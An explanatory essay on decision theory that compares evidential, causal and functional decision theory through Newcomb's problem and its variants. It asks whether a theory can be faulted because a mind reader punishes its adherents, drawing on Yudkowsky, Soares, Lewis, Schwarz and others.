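# Punishing the adherents of a decision theory, and the difference between using a theory and choosing by it

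## What is a decision theory, and how do the main ones differ?

Decision theory, which draws on philosophy, economics and statistics, is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. A decision theory is a rule for picking the option an agent should take, given what it believes and wants. Philosophers have proposed several such rules and argue over them largely through invented cases. In some of these cases, an adversary finds out which rule a person follows and makes the person worse off for following it. Whether that counts against the rule depends a good deal on what the rules are and where they differ.

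An option is something the agent can do, and an outcome is a way things may turn out. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a grower can sell her apples today for $600 or leave them on the trees until Saturday, when they will sell for $1,000 if there has been no frost and $100 if there has. She puts the chance of frost at 30 per cent. If each dollar counts as one unit of utility, as is usual in this literature, the expected utility of waiting is 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 100 = 730. This is more than the 600 she would get by selling today, so she should wait. If she put the chance of frost at 50 per cent, the expected utility of waiting would be 550, and she should sell today.

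It makes no difference which decision theory the grower holds. Her waiting does not cause frost and is no sign of frost either, so the chance is 30 per cent however she works it out. In general terms, the expected utility of an act *a* is

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. The main theories all accept this formula and disagree about the word "if". Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, the paper that set out the youngest of the main theories, present the whole dispute in this way.

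In evidential decision theory (EDT), the "if" is an ordinary conditional probability, the probability of the outcome given that the agent performs the act. A follower of EDT therefore takes the act she would be most pleased to learn she had taken. In causal decision theory (CDT), it is the probability the outcome would have if something outside set the act and left alone everything the act does not cause. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the corresponding expected utilities as E(U | A = a) and E(U(a)). In the case of smoking, the first is used to compare people who smoke with people who do not, and the second to compare a world where everyone smokes with a world where nobody does.

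In functional decision theory (FDT), the agent instead imagines varying the output of her decision function, the fixed rule that takes her from beliefs, goals and observations to an act. She chooses the output that would make the world go best, counting its effects everywhere the function is computed, including outside her own head.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969, is the standard case for separating these theories. A person stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Earlier, a predictor (an agent or machine that forecasts a person's choice and acts on the forecast before the person chooses) studied this person. She put the million in B if she forecast that the person would take B alone, and left B empty if she forecast that the person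 would take both. Her forecasts have been right 99 per cent of the time. She has now left, and the person can take either B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

Under EDT, the choice is evidence about the forecast. Given that the person takes only B, B is full with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000, evidently a slip.) Given that she takes both boxes, B is full with probability 0.01, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, and she should take only B.

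Under CDT, the choice doesn't affect what is in box B, because the predictor has already filled it or left it empty. Let *p* be the person's own probability that the million is there. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is. If she is self-aware, she will expect the predictor to have foreseen that she would take both boxes, and will put *p* near 0.01. The two options are then worth about $10,000 and $11,000, so under CDT she should still take both boxes.

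Under FDT, both the act and the forecast depend on the decision function, because the predictor made the forecast by modelling how this person decides. B is full with probability 0.99 if the function's output is "take B only", and with probability 0.01 if the output is "take both". The values are again $990,000 and $11,000, so a follower of FDT takes one box. She thinks it makes no sense to imagine her decision function giving a different answer while a good model of that function still gives the old one, but she does not believe that her choice sends a signal into the past.

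EDT and CDT can disagree even when the predictor is far less than 99 per cent accurate. Neal (2026) shows in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that if the predictor is right with probability *R*, EDT favours one box when *R* × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000 + (1 − *R*) × $1,000,000, that is, when *R* is above 0.5005. CDT favours two boxes at every *R*. Nozick supposed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor were 60 per cent accurate, but Neal, himself a two-boxer, thinks many people would still take one. He also argues that someone with ample funds and few scruples could stage such a problem today, using only statistical differences between groups of people.

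EDT and FDT have produced identical figures so far, but they differ in the smoking lesion problem. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless but correlated with a fatal cancer, because a lesion causes both the cancer and a love of smoking. A person values smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1,000,000. Under EDT she refrains, by the same calculation as in Newcomb's problem, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Under CDT she smokes, because refraining cannot remove a lesion. Under FDT she also smokes. Unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, the lesion does not model her decision function, so imagining a different output gives her no reason to imagine a different lesion.

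The example is a weaker objection to EDT than it looks. Refined versions of EDT allow smoking, but then they also recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares call the case badly confused because nobody in a population of EDT followers would smoke, so the correlation that deters them from smoking could not arise. Still, the example shows which correlations a follower of FDT considers and which she ignores when she weighs an act.

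### The transparent version

These calculations assume that the chooser has no separate clue about what the predictor did. Neal states this assumption and shows how easily a story can violate it. In one published vignette, a game-show contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and the predictor asked her only whether she was one. She knows that nearly all her fellow students take both boxes, so she can infer before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Neal points out that she might as well be able to see inside it.

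In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are see-through, so the chooser can see whether B holds the million. Yudkowsky and Soares, who credit this version to Gary Drescher, specify that the predictor put the million in B if and only if she forecast that the chooser, on seeing both boxes full, would leave A behind. Tying the forecast to that one situation avoids a problem with the simpler rule "fill B if the chooser will take one box". Under that rule, a contrary chooser could resolve to take both boxes when B is full and only B when it is empty, and no forecast about that chooser could come true.

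Followers of CDT and EDT choose differently when box B is opaque, but all take both boxes if they can see the million in B. A follower of CDT compares $1,001,000 for both boxes with $1,000,000 for B alone. A follower of EDT conditions on everything she knows, which now includes B's contents, so her choice gives her no further evidence about them and she compares the same two figures.

A follower of FDT takes only box B and leaves the $1,000 in A. She compares the possible outputs of her decision function for the input "both boxes full". If the output is "take B only", then with probability 0.99 the predictor foresees it, and she finds B full and takes the million. With probability 0.01 the predictor errs, and she finds B empty and takes the $1,000 from A. The expected value is $990,010. If the output is "take both", the predictor nearly always leaves B empty, and the expected value is 0.01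 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. So even though she can see the million, she evaluates two-boxing by imagining a situation in which B would probably be empty.

| | Value of taking only B | Value of taking both | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box, EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | one box |
| Opaque box, CDT | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | both |
| Opaque box, FDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | one box |
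| Both boxes seen to be full, EDT | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | both |
| Both boxes seen to be full, CDT | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | both |
| Both boxes seen to be full, FDT | $990,010 | $11,000 | one box |

Many philosophers find FDT's verdict here hard to accept. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee's report he later posted on his blog, Schwarz agrees that one-boxers mostly leave richer. But he holds that the rational choice is to take both boxes, because that guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. In his view, the person can see what the box contains, and what it would have held had FDT been a different theory is irrelevant to the choice.

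Yudkowsky and Soares reply with Parfit's hitchhiker, a case with the same structure. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will give him a lift only if she expects him to pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. On arrival he gains nothing by paying, just as the person in front of two full boxes gains nothing by leaving $1,000 behind. Yet many people think that he should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions deserve little trust when they depend so much on how the story is told. They also allow that the hitchhiker story has moral overtones. This weakens the parallel, because people could favour paying out of a sense of what one owes a rescuer rather than a view about rational choice.

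### Where FDT comes from, and what it leaves undefined

FDT grew out of discussions on LessWrong, an online forum. Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) summarized his timeless decision theory (TDT) in one sentence: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". He developed it at length in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) sketched what became updateless decision theory (UDT).

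Dai imagines a program choosing its own output for a given input. It considers every place in the world where that program, or a logically equivalent one, runs on that input, and it never discards the possibilities that its observations seem to rule out. His example is a coin toss called counterfactual mugging. If the coin lands heads, someone asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the agent receives $10,000, provided that a predictor forecasts it would have paid on heads. If the predictor is reliable, the expected value before the toss of being an agent that pays is 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950. A follower of UDT therefore hands over the $100 even after seeing heads, when it can no longer receive the reward. In its developed form, UDT chooses a whole policy as judged before any observation, where a policy is a rule that pairs each possible observation with an act. Yudkowsky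 and Soares say they also prefer to formulate FDT over policies, though this makes no difference for the problems in their paper.

All three theories share the idea that a decision is the output of a function, and that the same function can be computed in more than one place. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two working pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If each adds 6288 and 1048, both will show 7336. Both displays depend on what the sum is, and neither causes the other. An agent and a good predictor of that agent are related in the same way, which Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence.

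The calculator example also shows FDT's main difficulty. The sum of 6288 and 1048 must be 7336, and a decision function that outputs "take B only" on a given input also does so by logical necessity. To weigh two-boxing, a follower of FDT must suppose that the function outputs "take both", which is mathematically false. CDT has a worked-out method for supposing that an act were different, which is to set the act by hand in a diagram of causes and recompute whatever lies downstream. FDT needs a similar operation for mathematical facts, but Yudkowsky and Soares concede that "it's not clear how to define" one. They work around this by assuming that the agent already has a diagram of which facts depend on which outputs. They call the question of how to work out such a diagram from evidence "perhaps the largest open problem" for the theory.

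Schwarz adds that in ordinary mathematical reasoning, anything follows from a falsehood. If the supposition works that way, then supposing that FDT recommends two-boxing implies both that the box is empty and that it contains a million. He also asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT gives a different answer in one problem may assume that it gives its usual answers in all the others. If she may not, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of some other act in some other problem. He wonders why the theory does not use a supposition that could at least be true, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box here".

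Yudkowsky and Soares regard the problem as technical, and observe that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. The comparison is imperfect, because an open conjecture might really be false, whereas a follower of FDT who has worked out her own answer must suppose the opposite of something she knows. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, tried one approach based on diagrams and another based on searching for proofs, but no definition of this kind of reasoning has won general agreement. The lack of an agreed definition matters little in Newcomb's problem, because the story makes plain that the prediction tracks the decision. It matters more when a story leaves open whether some other person or machine is computing the same function as the agent.

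### The question about punishment

None of these theories is generally accepted. Neal notes that fifty-seven years of debate over Newcomb's problem have produced no consensus, and Sjölander complains that writers often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. An obvious measure is how well a theory's adherents do, where an adherent is an agent that makes its decisions by the theory's method. Schwarz objects to using that measure to argue for FDT, and imagines someone who punishes FDT's adherents by offering them only bad and worse options, while giving CDT's adherents splendid ones. An engineer building an agent for that world would be wise not to build one that follows FDT, but that alone would not show that FDT is mistaken about how to choose.

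## Can every decision theory be punished?

Schwarz's imaginary punisher targets adherents of FDT, but she could have targeted adherents of any theory X. A mind reader examines everyone who comes to her. She pays nothing to those who make their decisions by X's method and $1,000,000 to everyone else. She then gives each person a decision to make, between taking a $20 note and taking a $10 note. An adherent of X leaves with at most $20, and anyone else leaves with at least $1,000,010.

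This is enough to prove that no theory does best in every problem. Write W(T, D) for the amount that an adherent of theory T can expect to get in problem D. The claim that T does best everywhere is then

W(T, D) ≥ W(T′, D) for every problem D and every rival theory T′.

Let D be the mind reader's problem, with T in place of X. T's adherents get $20 at most and everyone else gets about a million dollars more, so the inequality fails. The same reasoning applies whatever T is, so the inequality fails for every theory. Each theory does badly in its own version of the problem, where its rivals do very well. This doesn't require a single problem in which all theories do badly.

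Amending the theory doesn't help. A new clause in X could tell its adherents to switch to another method whenever this mind reader is present, but the result would be a new theory, and a different mind reader could refuse to pay its adherents. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, makes the same point about a problem of his own. He distinguishes that problem from direct punishment because its outcome depends only on the act a person chooses.

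### Paying for a choice in another problem

The mind reader can also punish agents without checking which theory they hold. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one who pays an agent $1,000,000 if and only if she predicts that the agent would two-box in Newcomb's problem. Followers of CDT get the money, while followers of EDT and FDT get nothing, as does someone who holds no theory but would take one box out of superstition.

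Here the choice in Newcomb's problem is only a rough proxy for the theory, because EDT and FDT make the same choice. To pay followers of just one of them, a mind reader would have to ask about a case where the two disagree, such as the smoking lesion. Some such case must exist if the theories really differ. The forum post *The Dick Kick'em Paradox* defines two theories as different when they lead to different decisions in some scenario. So for any theory X and any rival Y, there is a problem in which they recommend different acts. A mind reader who pays only those who would choose Y's act in that problem makes X's adherents poorer than Y's, so X does not do best everywhere.

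The mind reader must be careful about which version of the other problem she asks about. In omnizoid's *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, part of a long online exchange with Heighn, who defends FDT, a demon pays a billion dollars to everyone who follows CDT or EDT. A commenter asked how the demon identifies these people, and observed that if he simulates people in a Newcomb-like problem, a follower of FDT who learns of this should two-box to get the billion.

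The same thing happens with smaller sums. Using the figures for the opaque box, a follower of FDT values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. If she knows that a reliable mind reader will add $1,000,000 for two-boxing, two-boxing is worth $1,011,000, and she takes both boxes. She is still an adherent of FDT, and she gets paid. To keep the money from her, the mind reader must ask what she would do in an ordinary Newcomb's problem, one in which she has never heard of any extra payment. (omnizoid replied only that his demon is omniscient, which turns the story back into the direct kind.)

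The indirect punisher penalizes people now for what they would do in some other situation, where they would have no reason to do otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares give a deliberately silly example, a game that punishes everyone who would take $100 in another of their cases, the cosmic ray problem. Followers of CDT would take the $100 and so do badly in the game, but Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject CDT, say that this is no evidence against it.

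### What people have used the argument to show

*The Dick Kick'em Paradox* uses the direct form to argue against testing decision theories with predictors. Its title character reads the minds of people he meets in the street. He leaves them alone if they believe in ADT and kicks them in the groin if they believe in BDT. Believers in ADT fare better, so by this reasoning ADT is the better theory. But the letters could stand for any two theories, so the same argument could prove that CDT is better than UDT or TDT. The post concludes that either we accept such proofs or something is wrong with the idea of mind-reading agents.

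A third possibility is that the proof goes wrong when it moves from "believers in ADT come off better here" to "ADT is the superior theory". Without that step, mind readers do no harm. Banning them would not solve the problem anyway, since a punisher could find out what people believe by asking them or reading what they publish.

One commenter on the post said that Dick Kick'em might as well go by whether an agent's source code uses tabs or spaces. That seems to me an accurate description of the case. The commenter also worried that working out which decision theory a piece of code implements might be as hard as the halting problem, the problem of telling whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no program can solve in general.

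That would be an obstacle to building a punisher who could classify every possible agent, but the punisher in the argument only has to be right about the people in the story.

Writing as Bentham's Bulldog, omnizoid returned to the subject in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), which disputes the claim that following FDT gets a person the most utility. He starts with the actual world, where academic philosophers would think him silly if he adopted FDT, which would make him sad, and he would lose the fun of arguing with its supporters. Then he imagines a government that passes a law to torture everyone who thinks FDT is the right view. FDT's supporters would not be better off in that country. He also gives an indirect version, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a box for people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem and leaves it empty for people who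 would one-box.

As he words it, the law punishes people for holding an opinion. A professor who defends FDT in print but makes all her decisions by habit would be tortured, while someone who reasons exactly as FDT prescribes but has never heard of it would be safe. This barely affects his point, since he could redraft the law to cover adherents, but it shows that the punishment can have little to do with anything a person decides.

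Commenters replied that the same law could name any theory. One of them said that for any theory, there is a possible world in which a powerful being rewards everyone who doesn't follow it and murders everyone who does. This is true, but Bentham's Bulldog needs only a case in which FDT's supporters end up worse off than other people, and the law is still such a case even if a different parliament could have outlawed CDT. The reply would be a good answer to someone who argued that the law makes FDT worse than CDT, which he doesn't.

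In his earlier exchange with Heighn, Schwarz used punishers to make a broader point, which he calls standard lore in decision theory, that it would sometimes be better to be irrational. His examples include roving bands who beat up followers of FDT and a demon who tortures only the very rational. The demon is the neatest example because he tortures people who perfectly follow the correct theory, whichever theory that is. It would therefore be a mistake to require that a correct theory's adherents always come out ahead.

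Yudkowsky and Soares grant that one can punish agents for using a specific decision procedure, and that in such cases "no decision theory is safe". They disagree with omnizoid about whether two-boxers in Newcomb's problem are also punished in this way, as omnizoid believes, or have simply made a costly choice.

### Why the argument cannot rank theories

In the mind reader's problem at the start, all the main theories recommend taking the $20 note. Suppose X is FDT. An adherent of FDT asks what would happen if her decision function gave a different output. She would still be deciding by FDT, so she still wouldn't get the million, and $20 is better than $10. Followers of CDT and EDT who know which theory they follow also take the $20. Because all three theories recommend the same choice, their advice can't explain why the FDT adherent ends up a million dollars poorer than the other two.

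*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a reply to the 2026 essay, applies this reasoning to a case where being an adherent is an advantage. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills box B for people who run an FDT-like procedure, whatever that procedure chooses. A follower of FDT who realizes this should take both boxes, because the prediction doesn't depend on her choice. She leaves with $1,001,000.

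The indirect punisher looks at what a theory recommends only in another problem, and only to decide whom to pay. She could just as easily pay the people who choose the other way. The table shows the payment each kind of adherent receives from five mind readers, assuming nobody knows about the payments in advance.

| Whom the mind reader pays | Adherent of CDT | Adherent of EDT | Adherent of FDT |
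|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone except adherents of CDT | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Everyone except adherents of EDT | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Everyone except adherents of FDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Those who would two-box in Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Those who would one-box in Newcomb's problem | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Each column adds up to $3,000,000. One could break the tie by arguing that some of these mind readers are more likely to exist than others, but that would be a claim about the world the agents live in.

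A very bad theory can also outperform all others. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a rule of choosing whichever act comes first alphabetically. Its followers usually do badly, but they do better than everyone else if a reliable predictor rewards exactly those who follow the rule and punishes the rest. Nobody would adopt alphabetical decision theory because of that result.

### Who claimed that FDT wins everywhere?

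The impossibility proof is a serious objection only to someone who has claimed that a theory wins everywhere, and the main papers on FDT do not claim this. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "dominance of that form is impossible". They say that FDT appears to be superior to CDT and EDT in fair problems, which are roughly those where the agent's beliefs are accurate and only her behaviour in the problem affects the outcome. They hope for a theory that matches or beats all its rivals in such problems, if someone can define fairness precisely, and they report that they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses. Their paper opens with the looser claim that FDT maximizes utility "more reliably" than CDT or EDT, without restricting this to fair problems, though even this does not mean that FDT always wins.

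Yudkowsky had already limited his case for TDT in a similar way, to problems where the outcome depends on what the agent decides and not on how she decides it. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares, presents FDT as solving particular cases, namely the counterexamples to EDT and to CDT.

Unrestricted statements are easier to find in informal discussion. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* quotes a forum contributor, AdamBell, who came to think that he should have been asking "which decision theory would lead to the greatest payoff". If this question is meant as a general test of theories, it has no stable answer, because a punisher can change which theory that is. But AdamBell was writing about Newcomb's problem and may have had only problems like it in mind.

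Bentham's Bulldog says that FDT's supporters like to claim that it gets you the most utility, but he doesn't name any of them. His torture law refutes that slogan but not the claim about fair problems. He thinks the slogan also fails when nobody is punishing anyone. In the smoking lesion problem, he says, followers of EDT are less likely to smoke and so have better health on average. This seems to be a mistake. If they refrain because of their theory, that doesn't change whether they have the lesion, so they get cancer as often as other people do, unless the lesion also affects who takes up EDT. They also give up the $1,000 that smoking was worth to them.

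He does consider a narrower version of the claim, that FDT gets you the most utility of the kind that depends on your decision algorithm. He replies that a defender of CDT can say CDT gets you the most utility causally, and a defender of EDT can say EDT gets you the most utility evidentially, so each theory wins by its own measure. Yudkowsky and Soares instead limit the problems the claim covers and keep the measure of success unchanged. To this he objects that Newcomb's problem is unfair in exactly the same way as his own examples.

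## Is Newcomb's problem already a punishment for holding a theory?

Defenders of CDT were already complaining in the 1970s that Newcomb's problem is unfair, long before Bentham's Bulldog's essay. They were responding to a taunt. One-boxers usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand, so one-boxers would ask, "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" Their argument was that both groups want money and everyone can foresee which group will get more, so the group that gets more must be choosing better.

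Gibbard and Harper (1978) argued in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and pays well for irrational behaviour, irrational people will get rich, and their money is no sign that they chose well. Lewis gave the same answer in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981): "the riches were reserved for the irrational". When he and his fellow two-boxers chose, there was no million for them to take. He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the money is in the box before the choice and the choice does not put it there.

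James Joyce, another defender of CDT, turned the exchange into a dialogue in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), and Yudkowsky quotes the dialogue at length. A psychologist predicts whether a person will refuse $1,000, and puts $1,000,000 in her account if he thinks she will. Rachel takes the $1,000 and Irene refuses it. When Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich, Rachel says that she is not the type the psychologist expects to refuse. She says she knew this, so she had good reason to think the million wasn't there and that $1,000 was the most she could get.

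Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Rachel admits that she does, and Irene takes this as a confession that taking the money wasn't so smart. Rachel replies that she envies Irene's options but does not endorse her choice. This position is coherent, just as a tenant can envy her neighbour's right to paint his walls and still dislike the colour he chose.

### Lewis's standoff

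Lewis wanted to know whether one-boxers had to accept this moral too. If a predictor can make rational people poor whatever rationality turns out to be, one-boxers should agree that riches don't show who is rational. So he tried to construct a case in which followers of EDT end up poor. He imagined a predictor who convincingly announces that he will leave a million for anyone he expects to make the choice EDT condemns, whichever that is.

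No predictor can leave the million exactly when he expects a choice that EDT condemns. Suppose EDT condemns one of the choices, whether taking one box or taking both. The predictor then leaves the million for people he expects to make that choice, so making it is strong evidence of a million, and EDT recommends it, which contradicts the supposition. If EDT instead rates the two choices equally, it condemns neither, so the predictor never leaves the million. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more, so the two choices are not equal.

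Someone suggested to Lewis that EDT might still recommend against one-boxing here. The chooser could reason that she will do whatever EDT recommends, so there is almost certainly no million for her, and she may as well take both boxes and get her thousand. Lewis answered that a person who is already certain she will follow EDT's recommendation is no longer deliberating about what to do.

So a follower of EDT can never face what a follower of CDT faces in Newcomb's problem, where she knows as she chooses that the million goes with the choice her theory condemns. She can still lose out if she doesn't know about the reward when she chooses, or if a mind reader pays people for the theory they hold, whatever they choose. But one-boxers can consistently reject the two-boxers' excuse, since they will never need it. Lewis regretfully called the dispute a standoff.

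### Payment for a decision or for a method

Yudkowsky tries to settle the dispute by asking what the predictor looks at. He imagines a theory, Q, whose followers take one box. A defender of CDT tells them that the predictor has decided to punish rational people, and that it is just as easy to imagine a predictor who punishes followers of Q. Yudkowsky agrees that such a predictor is imaginable, but it would be the direct punisher again, with boxes added, and would ignore what anyone chooses.

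Newcomb's predictor decides whether to fill box B by predicting which boxes a person will take, whatever theory that person holds. She would fill it for a follower of CDT if she expected that person to take only box B.

Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a case called the Alphabetical Box. Box A holds $1,000 and box B holds $2,000. A superintelligence will kill your three-year-old daughter unless you choose by taking whichever box comes first in the alphabet. It can monitor your thoughts, so if you take A because you have worked out that this will save her, you have chosen by weighing consequences, and she dies. Two people can therefore take the same box and get different results. If the superintelligence instead spared the daughter of anyone who took box A, an ordinary maximizer of expected utility would take A and do as well as someone who always picks alphabetically.

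The same contrast appears in decision theorists' tables, where each row is a decision and each entry is what a person gets for it. A table whose rows were theories, with $1,000,000 for followers of Q and $1,000 for followers of CDT, would persuade nobody that Q is more rational. Yudkowsky writes that we expect rational agents to work out the consequences of their options, and not to be "paid just for showing up".

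It is not enough to check that people who made the same choice have always got the same result. In Yudkowsky's example, everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week, and the few who took vaccine B were ill for a month. But B makes people of one genotype ill for a month and people of the other ill for only a day, and by coincidence only people of the first genotype have ever tried it. A person with the second genotype who knows all this would be foolish to take A.

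He therefore looks at the mechanism, meaning the full set of rules that determine each agent's outcome in a problem. A problem is decision-determined if those rules use no property of the agent except what sort of choice she makes at decisions she faces in that problem. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined because its rules use the agent's choice, both when the predictor fills the box and when she takes one box or both, but not her genes, name or method of reasoning. The rules can include chance, so the problem still qualifies if the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time.

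The smoking lesion problem fails this test, because whether a person gets cancer depends on the lesion. This counts in the test's favour, because although people who refrain from smoking are healthier on average in that story, hardly anyone on either side thinks this shows they were wise to refrain.

Strictly, Newcomb's problem as Nozick first printed it also fails. Yudkowsky points to a footnote in which Nozick says that the predictor leaves box B empty if she expects the person to decide by flipping a coin. Someone who takes one box because a coin landed heads therefore does worse than someone who takes one box after thinking about it, so the predictor is penalizing a method of deciding. Yudkowsky removes the clause by assuming that the predictor can foresee coin flips too. This change makes little difference to his argument, since followers of CDT do not flip coins and do badly with or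 without the footnote.

### Gloria

A defender of CDT can offer a narrower test. A problem is action-determined if the only facts about the agent that its rules depend on are actions she has already taken. Newcomb's problem fails this test, because the predictor acts on what the agent is going to do. Yudkowsky admits that the narrower test has "a scent of justice", since it holds people to account for what they have done and not for what somebody thinks they will do. He also grants that no agent can outperform a follower of CDT on action-determined problems.

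For the wider class he constructs an agent called Gloria. In any decision-determined problem, each way of deciding leads to the same outcome or the same gamble for everybody. Gloria knows what each way leads to, picks the one with the highest expected utility, and decides that way. With a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time, she sees that people who take both boxes average $101,000 and people who take only B average $900,000, so she takes only B. By construction, nobody can do better than Gloria on decision-determined problems. On action-determined problems she chooses as a follower of CDT would.

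Randy, a follower of CDT, watches Gloria and protests that she would be a thousand dollars richer if she took both boxes. He suspects she believes that her choice can change the past and fill the box. Yudkowsky says she needs no such belief, because she could be a short computer program that reads a description of the problem and looks up the best row.

Yudkowsky claims that a rational follower of CDT who expected to meet decision-determined problems would wish to be like Gloria. He says explicitly that he has not yet claimed she is rational. He has also not shown that any full decision theory behaves as she does. Gloria starts with a list of which decisions lead to which outcomes, but a follower of TDT or FDT must work out what depends on her decision, and nobody has yet fully defined how she should do that.

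Yudkowsky explains Randy's mistake with a pair of buttons. Randy can press a brown button for $1,000 or an orange one for $10,000, but pressing orange will also cancel a deposit of $1,000,000 due on Wednesday. If Randy knows about the deposit but ignores it when choosing, he will press orange and lose nearly a million dollars. Yudkowsky thinks two-boxers do the same, because they know that being the sort of person who takes both boxes leads the predictor to leave B empty, but they don't let this affect their choice.

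Randy's obvious answer is that pressing the orange button causes the loss of the deposit, but taking both boxes does not cause box B to be empty. The comparison will persuade someone who already thinks that both causal and non-causal dependence should count, but to anyone else it only redescribes what CDT's followers do on purpose.

Yudkowsky and Soares later replaced this apparatus with their informal idea of a fair problem, whose outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. They count Newcomb's problem as fair. They write that it "doesn't punish rational agents; it punishes two-boxers", and that anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box. They allow that an agent may have no say in which decision procedure she runs, but they think it is a different claim to say that she has no say in what she does.

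They also argue that a two-boxer who relies only on the complaint about rewarded irrationality assumes what she needs to prove, because whether one-boxing is irrational is the question in dispute. The complaint is a good explanation when a theory already known to be bad does well in an odd case, such as when a predictor pays people for choosing alphabetically.

### Is a predicted choice like the colour of one's eyes?

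In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), Wells tries to defend two-boxing with a case called Bluecomb. It has the usual two boxes, but an observer filled the opaque one yesterday if he judged that the person had blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and makes $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and makes $1,000. Blue is far richer, but he gives up $1,000 every month for nothing, while Green takes all the money available to him.

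Wells treats the taunt about riches as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers are richer on average, and the proposed explanation is that they choose rationally. In Bluecomb the better explanation is eye colour, because the observer gives blue-eyed people a chance at the million and denies it to others. Suppose Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan and expects people to take one box if and only if they have a certain neural property, E. One-boxers tend to have E and two-boxers tend to lack it. Wells concludes that E explains the gap in wealth, as eye colour did in Bluecomb, so riches are again no evidence of rationality.

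But it matters what E is. If E is only a mark that tends to go with one-boxing, then the payoff depends on something about the agent other than her decision, and the problem is not decision-determined. A person who lacks E and takes one box will probably get nothing. This case has the same structure as the smoking lesion, and a follower of FDT would take both boxes too. If instead the scan gives the predictor a working model of how the person will decide, then a person has E because she will take one box after thinking the matter over. Eye colour is a poor comparison for that, since it doesn't depend on how a person reasons about the boxes.

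This reply has a drawback. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, points out that most ways of predicting people rely on traits that correlate with their choices. Perhaps Scots tend to take one box and English people two, and the predictor knows only where the chooser comes from. A follower of FDT should then take both boxes, although the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her prediction. MacAskill also doubts that there is a sharp line between such correlations and modelling a person's mind. One could start with a brute physical process that correlates with people's choices and gradually make it more like a mind that models them. At some point FDT's advice would have to switch from two-boxing to one-boxing. The verdict on whether the problem is fair would switch too, which is awkward if we use fairness to decide when an agent's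 poverty counts against their theory.

Neal defends two-boxing in the cases that someone could stage today, but thinks that a near-perfect predictor would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts. If such a simulation is conscious, as some theories of mind imply, a person facing the boxes cannot tell whether she is the original or the copy. If she is the copy, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so Neal argues that CDT recommends taking only one box. On his view, CDT's followers get the million from the most accurate predictors and are not punished in those cases. The difficulty remains when the predictor models a person's decision quite well and she is sure that she is not part of the model.

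In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* (2019), Ahmed attacks the two-boxers' excuse that they never had an opportunity to get more than a thousand, which he calls the "opportunity defence". He compares it with a case from the debate over free will, in which a person does something of her own accord while an onlooker stands ready to make her do it if she wavers. People who use such cases typically say that the onlooker deprives her of the opportunity to do otherwise, even though he never intervenes. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this cannot use the opportunity defence in Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers who deny that the onlooker deprives her of that opportunity can keep their excuse.

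### Does each side win on its own ground?

MacAskill's sharper objection is that the appeal to fair problems is circular. Yudkowsky and Soares cannot define the class of fair problems exactly, and he says they cannot explain why it is interesting either. Like Bentham's Bulldog, he adds that saying FDT does better in the standard cases begs the question, since each theory has its own measure of expected utility.

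The second half of this is less damaging than it sounds. Yudkowsky and Soares often measure success by the average amount of money an agent would get if she faced a problem many times. Lewis counts the money the same way his opponents do, but he denies that this shows who chose well.

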